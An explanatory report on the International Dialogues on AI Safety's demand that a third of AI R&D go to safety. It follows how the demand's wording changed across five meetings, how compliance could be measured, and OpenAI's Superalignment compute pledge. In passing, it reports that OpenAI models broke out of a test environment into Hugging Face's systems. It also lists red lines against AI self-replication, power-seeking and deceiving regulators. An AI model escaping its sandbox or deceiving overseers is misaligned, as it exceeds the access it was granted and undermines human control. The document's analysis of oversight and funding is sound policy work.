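# The one-third safety spending demand in the International Dialogues on AI Safety

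## The Ditchley Park meeting and what its statement asks for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford in England. Nineteen people signed the joint statement from that meeting. It ends with an unusually concrete request that leading AI developers spend at least one third of their AI research and development (R&D) on safety, and that governments fund safety research in at least the same proportion. The group repeated this one-third demand in different words at its second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024.

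Safety research is, roughly, work meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. People in the field disagree about where it ends and ordinary product development begins, and that boundary determines what a company may count towards its third. The demand applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies and institutes that build the most capable general-purpose models.

### Who met and who signed

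Four people convened the Ditchley meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, handled the practical work. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023) lists FAR.AI's partners as the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley.

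Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the meeting and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which now hosts the series, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. This matters because the group makes demands about how those labs spend their money.

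The participants met from 18 to 20 October 2023. More than 20 scientists and governance experts came, and only some of them signed, as Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) records. The organisers held the statement back until 31 October. Governments were about to gather for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which opened the next day, 1 November, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). (The IDAIS website gives 31 October as the date of the Ditchley meeting itself, but that is the date of the release.)

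The official release, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), lists 19 signatories. Most are university professors, among them Dawn Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, Ed Felten of Princeton and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield of Toronto. Four held posts at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Heide and Adam Gleave, chief executive of FAR.AI, also signed, as did a doctoral student from Zurich and Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's AI office. The IDAIS website now lists McGurk, who is not on the original list, as a twentieth signatory.

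*International AI safety dialogues*, a guide to such meetings from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests inviting people from third countries, partly because participants may then be less inclined to see the event as a contest between the United States and China. The Ditchley list includes Canada, Britain and Switzerland.

All the signatories signed as individuals. The release prints their posts beside their names, but no university, company or ministry is a party to the text, and nobody on the list gives a current job at one of the large AI companies. The people making the promise therefore did not control the budgets. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the statement as "enacted" in its entry *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)*, but that is only a cataloguing category, and the statement is not binding on anyone.

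### The place of the demand in the statement

Most of the statement concerns regulation. The signatories want governments to make developers register any model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of frontier models. They also want governments to set red lines. If a system crossed one, its developer would have to shut down the system and every copy of it immediately. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, both during training and before deployment, that their systems will not cross those lines.

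The spending demand comes at the end of the statement, in the last sentence of a paragraph about problems nobody yet knows how to solve. The signatories write that adequate safety will take "immense research progress" and name three aims: advanced systems must demonstrably follow their designers' intent and appropriate norms, they must withstand both malicious users and rare failures, and humans must keep sufficient control of them. To achieve these aims, the signatories want a worldwide network of safety and governance institutions.

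The order makes sense because a rule that developers must prove a system safe depends on the available methods of proof. Without such methods, the rule either halts development or turns into paperwork. In the release, Russell insisted that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Ya-Qin Zhang focused on funding, saying that governments and companies should "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering".

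The red lines concern what a system can do, whereas the one-third demand concerns spending, so a developer could meet it in full while learning very little about safety.

### The clause on developers

In the English text, the signatories ask leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment" of "one third of their AI R&D" for AI safety. They do not define "leading". They ask for laws on registration and audits, but not for a law to enforce this commitment.

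"One third of their AI R&D" most naturally means a third of the total, safety included. If a developer spends S on safety and C on all its other AI R&D, then S must be at least (S + C)/3. This simplifies to S ≥ C/2, or at least one dollar on safety for every two dollars on everything else.

The cost of meeting the demand depends on whether a developer moves money from other AI work or adds new money. A hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion on AI R&D, including $100 million on safety, could keep its total fixed, raising safety spending to about $333 million and cutting everything else from $900 million to about $667 million. If it instead left its other work alone, it would have to raise safety spending to $450 million, bringing the total to $1.35 billion. Only the first option slows the building of more capable systems, and the signatories express no preference between the two.

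Tsinghua AIR published the Chinese text alongside the English. Translated closely, the Chinese clause asks leading developers to promise that at least one third of AI R&D funds will go to AI safety research. This is narrower than the English in two ways. First, 经费 (*jingfei*) means funds, so the third is clearly a share of money. The English word "spending" also suggests money, but the English gives no unit for "R&D". Second, the Chinese specifies safety *research* (安全研究), while the English says only "AI safety", which could include the staff who filter a chatbot's answers.

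A third word, 安全 (*anquan*), has the opposite effect because it covers both safety and security. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, translates it as "safety/security" in the name of a Chinese industry committee in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*. A developer reading the Chinese text could reasonably argue that protecting its models from theft counts toward the one-third. That argument would be harder to make from the English text.

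Neither language settles the practical questions:

- What counts as safety? The three aims in the paragraph (alignment, robustness, human control) are a start, but much of the work that makes a model follow instructions also makes it easier to sell. The share one computes can move a long way with the definition.
- Does computing count? A frontier developer's R&D consists of people and of very expensive chips. A company could put a third of its researchers on safety, give them little computing time, and fall well short of a third of its spending.
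- By when? There is no date, not even a vague one.
- Who checks? The audits that the signatories propose cover information security and the safety of models. Developers would also hand the authorities their risk assessments, their risk-management policies and predictions of how their systems will behave. Budgets are not on the list.

The last and most awkward gap is that the Ditchley proposals give outsiders no right to check a developer's claim to have reached one third. The developer could base that claim on its own definition of safety spending and its own accounts.

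### A proportion of what?

The clause on governments is less clear. In it, the signatories ask government agencies to fund "academic and non-profit AI safety and governance research", and to do so "in at least the same proportion". That proportion is one third, but they don't specify one third of what. The Chinese phrase (至少以同等比例, "at least in equal proportion") doesn't either.

Suppose a country's government spends $3 billion a year on AI R&D and its developers spend $60 billion. These figures are invented.

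- On an own-budget reading, the government owes one third of its own AI R&D money, which is $1 billion a year.
- On a matching reading, public money should stand in the same proportion to the developers' R&D as the developers' own safety spending does. That is one third of $60 billion, or $20 billion a year, nearly seven times everything the government now spends on AI R&D.

The matching reading is grammatically possible, since the developers' R&D is the only quantity the sentence mentions, but it would be a startling request to make so casually. The signatories very likely meant the own-budget reading, which Concordia AI assumed in its summary. There, developers and governments alike devote a third of "their AI R&D funding" to safety or governance research.

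Even so, the own-budget reading leaves unclear which spending the one-third applies to. The clause names universities and non-profits as the recipients, so, read literally, it would not count grants to companies or work in state laboratories. Suppose the imaginary government gives $1.2 billion of its $3 billion to universities and non-profits, and the rest to defence laboratories and industry. If the one-third applies to the full $3 billion, $1 billion of that $1.2 billion must go to safety and governance, leaving $200 million for academic AI research on every other subject unless the government finds new money. If it applies only to the academic and non-profit part, the obligation falls to $400 million.

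The statement includes governance research, meaning work on laws, institutions and oversight, only in its demand on governments. It also does not specify whether a company may count its policy researchers towards its own third.

### The same figure a week earlier

Before the Ditchley statement was released, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) had already asked "major tech companies and public funders", in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into "ensuring safety and ethical use". Insurance Journal reported this on 24 October 2023. The Ditchley participants had met before that date and released their statement after it, so the dates do not show which text was the other's source for the figure.

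Six of the paper's 24 authors signed at Ditchley: Song, Hadfield and all four convenors. The others include Geoffrey Hinton (a third Turing Award winner), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and two more scholars at Chinese universities, Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao.

The differences in wording affect how the third is calculated. Bengio and colleagues ask both companies and public funders for a share of "their AI R&D budget", with no restriction on who receives the public money. This is the best evidence for the own-budget reading of the Ditchley clause, because so many people put their names to both documents. The purpose is wider in the paper, since "ethical use" could cover work on discrimination or misinformation, which the paper treats as present harms that deserve attention alongside the larger future ones. The developers' third at Ditchley was for "AI safety"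 alone, so a company with a large fairness team might meet the paper's target but not Ditchley's.

Press coverage made it even less clear what the third was a third of. Insurance Journal described it as a third of research and development "funding" for both companies and governments. IBTimes UK described it as a third of governments' funding and a third of companies' R&D "resources", which could include staff time and computing.

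In May 2024 the journal *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which kept the one-third figure and had 25 authors according to the University of Oxford (2024). In a release that appears in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, the journal's publisher summarised the request to large technology companies and public funders as "at least one-third of their budgets" for assessing and mitigating risks. The 2023 wording makes it much more likely that the release's writer dropped "AI R&D" to save space than that the request covered a third of everything a technology company spends.

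### Why one third?

The Ditchley statement and the 2023 paper both give reasons for spending much more on AI safety, but neither explains why the share should be one third rather than a quarter or a half. The Ditchley signatories call AI safety a global public good, meaning that its benefits reach everyone, including those who did not pay, and they want both public and private money spent on it. Bengio and colleagues argue that making systems more capable will not by itself solve some safety problems, and that companies in a race may neglect expensive testing. They compare such companies to manufacturers who save money by releasing waste into rivers. When the *Science* version came out, Jan Brauner, one of the paper's authors, said more bluntly in a University of Oxford release that the field treats safety and ethics "as an afterthought".

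These are decent arguments for a minimum level of safety spending, but they don't establish what that level should be. If safety work costs the developer who does it and benefits everybody, each developer will tend to do too little, and a common minimum would keep the careful ones from falling behind. A voluntary minimum protects them less, because a developer who honours it when others don't still bears the cost alone.

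The closest thing to a rationale is a phrase in the 2023 paper, where Bengio and colleagues describe the third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", meaning what a system can do. That suggests they intended rough parity. But a third for safety matches capabilities funding only if another third of R&D goes to work that is neither. If all R&D is one or the other, capabilities work gets two thirds, twice as much as safety.

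A figure based on need would start with the research problems and estimate the cost of each. The 2023 paper gives no cost estimates, but it does list five groups of problems: overseeing systems that can exploit weaknesses in their testing, making them robust in new situations, understanding their inner workings, detecting dangerous abilities early, and preparing for failures that have so far been mostly theoretical.

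## How the demand changed in the later statements

The Ditchley group met again in Beijing less than five months later and repeated the one-third demand more clearly. At Venice in September 2024, the signatories asked for only "a significant fraction", and by the London meeting of April 2026 they asked for money without specifying a share.

| Meeting | Date | Who should pay | Share named | Purpose |
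|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | AI developers and government funders | At least one third of their AI R&D budget | Safety |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | States, philanthropists, corporations and experts | "A significant fraction" of global AI R&D spending | Independent research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Not specified in the published summaries | None in the published summaries | Research on safe-by-design AI |
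| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Mainly governments; developers for their own safeguards | None | Defence against cyberattacks and biological misuse |

### Beijing: a third of each budget

Most of the Beijing text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), concerns five proposed red lines. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of those things.

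The spending demand appears near the end, in a paragraph on technical collaboration, after mentions of visiting-researcher programmes and conferences. The signatories want AI developers and government research funders alike to devote to safety "at least one third of their AI R&D budget".

The Ditchley wording left open whether governments' safety spending should be based on their own AI R&D budgets or on what companies spend. In the later wording, "their" refers to both developers and governments, so each government is asked to spend a third of its own AI R&D budget on safety.

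The Ditchley signatories had wanted public money to go to academic and non-profit work, and had included governance research. The Beijing clause mentions neither, so a government could count a grant to a company or a state laboratory, and it is unclear whether a study of AI law qualifies. The clause also omits the word "leading". Read literally, it would require even a five-person start-up to spend a third of its budget on safety, which the signatories are very unlikely to have meant.

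They also write that the field will need "additional funding". This suggests new money rather than money moved from other AI work, although a developer that only reassigned existing staff would still satisfy the clause. There are still no definitions, deadline or means of checking.

### What the executives' signatures commit their companies to

Twenty-four people signed the Beijing statement, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. Unlike the Ditchley signatories, they included people then working at large AI developers: Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Concordia AI found their signatures notable because neither had previously expressed much concern about frontier AI risks.

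Zhang Peng's signature is the more interesting of the two because a chief executive has real influence over a budget. Having signed, Zhang can fairly be asked what share Zhipu spends on safety, and would find it awkward to call a third absurd. But Zhipu is not obliged to spend anything, since the text names no company as a party and sets no penalty, and a later chief executive could disregard it. Outsiders can infer even less about ByteDance from Li's signature, because a head of research may have a say over which projects go ahead without deciding the size of the whole budget. Concordia AI also concluded that the two companies had not committed to any concrete safety measures.

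Even committed signatories sometimes asked for less than a third. HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the Beijing meeting, had signed at both Ditchley and Beijing. In a roundtable published on 26 March 2024, about two weeks after the Beijing meeting, he called for at least 10 or 15 percent of AI R&D to go to safety and security, and pointed out that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 percent of their R&D costs on safety. Ten percent is one dollar on safety for every nine on everything else, compared with one for every two under the statement's demand. Concordia AI noted that Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four convenors, had also publicly asked for less than a third.

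The organisers also left the spending demand out of their announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), which lists the red lines. It reports that on the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

### Venice: a common fund

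Six months later the group met in Venice, with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, as co-host. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. Countries should agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies. Developers should have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before they deploy a model above a set level of capability. A series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds should pay for independent research and grow to "a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures".

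A common fund works differently from a quota inside each budget. Suppose AI R&D worldwide comes to $300 billion a year and one developer accounts for $30 billion of it (both figures are invented). The Beijing wording would require that developer to spend $10 billion on safety, whatever its competitors do. It would control the money, choose the projects and employ the researchers. The Venice wording doesn't require any particular sum from it. Funds worth 5 percent of world spending would have $15 billion a year, funds worth 20 percent would have $60 billion, and either could be called a significant fraction.

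The quota applies to each developer separately. If developer *i* spends Rᵢ on AI R&D, its safety spending Sᵢ must be at least Rᵢ/3. The funds only have to meet a collective target, F ≥ φR, where F is the money in the funds, R is worldwide R&D spending and φ is a fraction that the signatories leave open. A developer that gives nothing therefore breaks no rule if others contribute enough, which gives everyone a reason to wait for the others.

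One large advantage of the fund is that researchers outside the companies would decide what to study and could publish results that a developer might prefer to keep quiet. But a developer that already spends 40 percent of its R&D budget on safety in-house would get no credit for it, because none of that money is in the fund.

The statement is unclear about who would pay. In the opening summary, the signatories call on governments and philanthropists to provide the money, so that the research stays independent. In the detailed section, they add corporations and "experts" to the groups that should make the research possible through the funds. In the official Chinese translation, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), all four groups are to set up the funds. Based on the summary, a company could conclude that it does not have to contribute.

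The purpose of the funds also changed. Besides basic safety research, they would support the development of verification methods, which would let a government confirm that a developer's test results are genuine and that the protections described in its safety case are in place. States might later use these methods to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories mention independent audits, software that keeps audit trails and mechanisms built into AI chips. These would check claims about systems and how developers train them, but not what a developer spends.

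### A version with the third still in it

*Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, published a different text of the Venice proposals. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the three recommendations "in full", and in that version the funds should eventually reach "a funding target amounting to a third of AI research and development".

Nathan Gardels edits *Noema* and co-founded the institute, so this source was close to the meeting. The article wrongly places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park instead of Ditchley, but that is a much smaller error than printing an entirely different sentence would be. The two texts also differ elsewhere. In the *Noema* version, a safety case must show "a low probability of harm", while the official version requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The English copies from AGORA and Tsinghua AIR both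 have "a significant fraction", and the Chinese translation has 重要比例, "an important proportion".

Most likely, Gardels printed a late draft and somebody replaced the number before the official release. Neither version records who did so or why.

The one-third demand in *Noema* was also much larger than the one in Beijing. With worldwide AI R&D spending at $300 billion a year, the funds would need $100 billion a year, all of it for independent research. Spending on developers' own safety teams would not count.

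### Shanghai: safe by design

The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive people. The organisers' summary on the series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists three requests: safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and the development of "safe-by-design" systems, which have safety built in from the beginning. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the last as a call for investment in research.

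Neither summary of the Shanghai statement mentions a share. The organisers' omission is weak evidence that the statement set none, because their announcement of the Beijing statement also left out a figure that was in the text. Concordia AI's omission is stronger evidence, because its newsletter had reported the one-third figure after both Ditchley and Beijing, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, took part in the Shanghai dialogue and signed its statement. The Shanghai statement probably set no share, though the summaries alone can't prove it.

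The other signatories Concordia AI names include Hinton, Bengio, Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the model developer Stepfun. Dan Hendrycks also signed. He directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States and advises Elon Musk's company xAI.

Safe-by-design research is also hard to count toward a spending quota. If one team designs a system to be both capable and safe, somebody has to decide how much of the team's spending on salaries and computing counts as safety spending.

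### London: money for defence

For the fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London, the participants turned to people who might use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. The signatories' requests for money, in the English text that accompanies Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), are scattered through the statement:

- Governments should fund "sustained safety research" to strengthen the safeguards that stop people from using AI models for biological harm.
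- Public investment should make critical digital infrastructure more resilient, for example by modernising old systems.
- Governments should also invest in detecting, containing and responding to biological threats.
- Developers should invest in safeguards such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, and should keep paying for the monitoring of misuse.

The request for safety research covers only safeguards against biological misuse, not AI safety in general. Much of the rest isn't AI R&D. For example, a water company that replaces vulnerable software is protecting itself against AI, but the cost wouldn't appear in an AI research budget, so it wouldn't count toward a target of one third of AI R&D spending.

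The London statement is firmest on testing. The signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack capability that would trigger tests before release and, where needed, a delay. They want these thresholds fixed "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but the compact would not cover spending.

### Why the figure disappeared

The Ditchley and Beijing statements both included the one-third demand and a request that developers prove their systems safe, so the idea that the second replaced the first doesn't fit the dates well. At Ditchley the signatories already wanted developers to convince regulators, and the Beijing text sets out the burden of proof in the paragraph just before the one-third demand. The Venice signatories described the duty of proof in far more detail, and a developer that must produce a convincing safety case has to spend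 whatever that takes, whether 5 percent or 60. This helps to explain why spending became less prominent. It doesn't explain why the Venice signatories dropped the number, because they still wanted a great deal of money for research and still measured it against AI R&D.

The change of subject almost fully explains why the London statement has no spending figure, and partly explains why the Shanghai statement has none. It doesn't explain the omission from the Venice statement, where research funding was one of the three main proposals and a figure would have fitted.

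A change of signatories looks like a weaker explanation. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists 25 Beijing signatories, one more than Concordia AI counted, and lists 18 of them as Venice signatories too. All four convenors are among the 18, and all four signed again in London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Resistance from industry doesn't fit neatly either, because the executives from Zhipu and ByteDance signed the text that included the one-third demand but not the Venice one. However, the new signatories in Venice included two people who work at frontier developers, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie, and an official from Singapore's technology regulator. A single objector can get a number removed from a consensus text, so the overlap in names doesn't rule this explanation out.

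The remaining explanation, that a number was hard to agree on, has the best evidence for Venice. The *Noema* text very probably shows that a third was considered and then dropped. HongJiang Zhang, who also signed at Venice, had publicly asked for half as much or less. But this does not show that the group had come to think a third was too high. They may have objected to putting that much money into common funds, or to fixing any number when nobody had worked out what the research would cost.

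The official Venice and London texts do not retract the one-third demand, and neither summary of the Shanghai statement reports a retraction. The Venice statement cites the Beijing red lines by name but does not mention the Beijing spending clause. The one-third figure is therefore best cited as the group's position in October 2023 and March 2024.

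## How to tell whether one third is being spent

A developer meets the one-third demand if safety spending makes up at least one third of all its AI R&D spending, safety included. This is hard to check because the statements leave open what counts toward each figure, and companies rarely publish the figures.

### One developer, four answers

A hypothetical developer spends $9 billion a year on AI R&D. Of this, $0.3 billion goes to alignment research, which aims to make systems follow their designers' intent. Another $0.5 billion goes to evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and $0.7 billion goes to security to keep outsiders from stealing the models. The developer also spends $1.5 billion on training that makes its models both more useful and less harmful. The remaining $6 billion pays for everything else.

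| What counts as safety | Safety spending | Share of $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | $0.3 billion | 3.3% |
| Plus evaluations | $0.8 billion | 8.9% |
| Plus security | $1.5 billion | 16.7% |
| Plus training that serves both purposes | $3.0 billion | 33.3% |

Under the widest definition the developer meets the target without hiring anyone or running one extra experiment.

Alignment research and evaluations clearly fit the aims in the Ditchley text. It is less clear that security does. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) treats safety (how a system behaves) and security (protecting the system itself) as separate but complementary disciplines.

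The $1.5 billion of mixed training matters most, because it is half of the widest total. Mixed training includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes it as a current technique for aligning AI, but a company that cared only about sales would also pay for much of it.

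One fair rule is to count only the extra cost. If the developer would have spent $1.2 billion of the $1.5 billion anyway to make a product people want, only the other $0.3 billion counts as safety. Total safety spending is then $1.8 billion, or 20 percent. But this rule requires someone to estimate what the developer would have done otherwise, and the developer knows far more about that than any outsider.

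### Money, computing or staff

The choice of total can matter as much as the definition of safety. Suppose $7 billion of the same developer's $9 billion is for computing and $2 billion is for staff, while the alignment team's $0.3 billion is $0.1 billion for computing and $0.2 billion for staff. Alignment then gets 3.3 percent of total spending, 1.4 percent of computing spending and 10 percent of staff spending, and the developer would presumably publicize the 10 percent.

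Money is the best measure because it is the most natural reading of the statements, but the result depends on accounting choices. Suppose the developer buys $5 billion of research chips that last five years, and its $9 billion R&D total includes one year's share of that cost, $1 billion. If it charged the whole purchase to the first year, the total would be $13 billion, and the share spent on safety, $3 billion in both cases, would fall from 33.3 to 23.1 percent.

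A figure from August 2026 shows how easily a percentage can mislead. After its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the company Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). The monitoring's share of OpenAI's total computing is unknown because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, the company did not disclose how much of that total is monitored. The monitoring would use about 2 percent of the total if a tenth of it were monitored, and about 10 percent if half were.

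OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Those delays may have cost it more than the monitoring did, but lost time wouldn't appear in a spending share.

Besides a company's annual accounts, an outside checker would therefore need at least a list of projects with the pay and computing charged to each, a written rule for dividing the spending on projects that are only partly about safety, and the right to compare the list with the company's computing logs. The checker would also have to apply the same rule every year, since a developer could otherwise raise its reported share just by changing what counts as safety spending.

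### What compliance would cost

If only alignment research counts, the invented developer's safety share starts at 3.3 percent. To reach one third of a fixed $9 billion budget, it must raise safety spending from $0.3 billion to $3 billion and cut all its other R&D by 31 percent, from $8.7 billion to $6 billion.

If the developer keeps its other R&D spending at $8.7 billion, it has to raise safety spending to half that amount, $4.35 billion, which brings total R&D to $13.05 billion. This would take $4.05 billion of new money and make its alignment programme more than fourteen times as large.

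Under a narrow definition, evaluations and security count as "other R&D", so a developer looking for $2.7 billion of cuts could start with them. It would then report a higher safety share while testing its models less and guarding them worse. For this reason alone, a workable definition probably has to include evaluations, even though that makes the target easier to reach.

### What the available figures count

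The nearest thing to a comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators, none of which is the share of spending that goes to safety. This is a little surprising, because two of its seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, signed the Ditchley statement.

The institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff work in each of their safety teams. Only Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement, gave a number. It reported "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcounts. Even Z.ai's figure isn't enough to calculate a share without the number of its other R&D staff.

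The grades don't show what share of its budget a company spends on safety. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, based on things such as its testing, its published safety framework and its openness. A company could do all of that well on 5 percent of its budget or badly on 30 percent. The 2025 edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came closer to judging resources, because its advice to OpenAI begins with "Rebuild lost safety team capacity".

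Olson's (2026) newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gives a "rough estimate" of safety staffing. According to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate is about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. The total includes all employees, so salespeople and lawyers lower the percentage. If half the employees worked in R&D, the safety share of R&D staff would be nearer 7 percent. According to the summary, the column also doesn't define "safety", and the counts range from two or three people at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI. As a rough guide, the estimate suggests that safety staffing is far below a third under any narrow definition. We can infer little from it about spending on computing, where most of the money probably goes.

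Safety's share of published research is also low. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, put it at about 2 percent of AI research articles between 2017 and 2022. That figure includes papers from everywhere, mostly universities, and a cheap theoretical paper counts as much as an experiment on thousands of chips. Counting only the developers' own papers would probably overstate safety's share instead, because a company has commercial reasons to keep its best methods for building stronger models secret and fewer reasons to hide its safety work.

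For governments, totals are easier to find than safety spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American public AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. One third of that average is about $570 million. The United Kingdom committed $454.4 million in 2024, one third of which is about $150 million. These totals probably include purchases that aren't R&D. If so, one third of R&D spending alone would be less.

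Government funding for safety research varies by country, according to the Paris Peace Forum. Canada's safety institute has a research programme of about 27 million Canadian dollars, and Britain runs several grant schemes open to outside researchers. Neither the Japanese nor the American institute funds outside research, though the American one tests models. A government that spent generously on its own testing institute could therefore satisfy the Beijing wording but not the Ditchley wording, which specifies academic and non-profit recipients.

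### Why one dollar in 400 is a different measure

The Paris Peace Forum also reports that for every $400 invested in advancing AI capabilities each year, roughly one dollar goes to philanthropically funded research on AI safety and security. This ratio of 0.25 percent is not directly comparable to the 33 percent that the scientists asked for, because it leaves out safety research funded by companies and governments.

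The $1 covers only money from foundations and private donors, about $200 million a year, and leaves out what developers spend on their own safety teams. The $400 covers worldwide investment from all sources. The $1 would not change even if every frontier developer devoted half its R&D budget to safety.

The ratio of one to 400 also doesn't match the Forum's note on its method, which puts capability investment on the order of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. With safety spending of $200 million, that ratio implies only $80 billion of capability investment. If capability investment were $300 billion, the ratio would be one to 1,500.

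Similar caution applies to donations from non-profits linked to a developer. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to OpenAI, pledged to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Fortune (2026) reported that the money is for life science and health research as well as for reducing some of the harms of AI. Some of it may pay for good safety research, but it is philanthropy and doesn't count toward the share of R&D that the company spends on safety.

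### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

One frontier developer, OpenAI, did promise a specific share of its compute. On 5 July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, it announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike, to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said that over those four years it would give this work 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date".

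With that wording, OpenAI pledged much less than a fifth of its computing. "Secured to date" limits the pledge to computing the company had secured by July 2023. If it had secured 100 units by then and has 1,000 three years later, the pledge is still for 20 units, or 2 percent of the new total. The pledge also sets no schedule, so the company could put off most of the spending until the last year.

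However, the computing was for a fairly narrow purpose, aligning superintelligence. OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe, though it expected "many teams to contribute".

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) then cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of it at the end.

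These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But they agree with each other and with Leike, who spoke under his own name, so the team was very likely short of computing power. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because its announcement did not reserve all the computing power for one team.

OpenAI soon relied on that ambiguity. In 2024 a group of senators asked the company, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing it was giving to safety. OpenAI replied that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company. On 1 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same in a post, reported by NDTV, that omitted the words "secured to date". His version therefore sounds like a fifth of all current computing, but it also widens the purpose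 from aligning superintelligence to safety efforts of any kind, which could include the ChatGPT work that the 2023 announcement had set apart.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person in every area) had left. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the literal terms, but it has not published the figures outsiders would need to check.

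This episode is the best available test of a voluntary spending promise, and the result is discouraging. OpenAI chose its own percentage, which was smaller than a third and measured against a fixed past total. Less than a year later, people inside and outside the company disagreed about what it had promised.

### Relabelling and overlap

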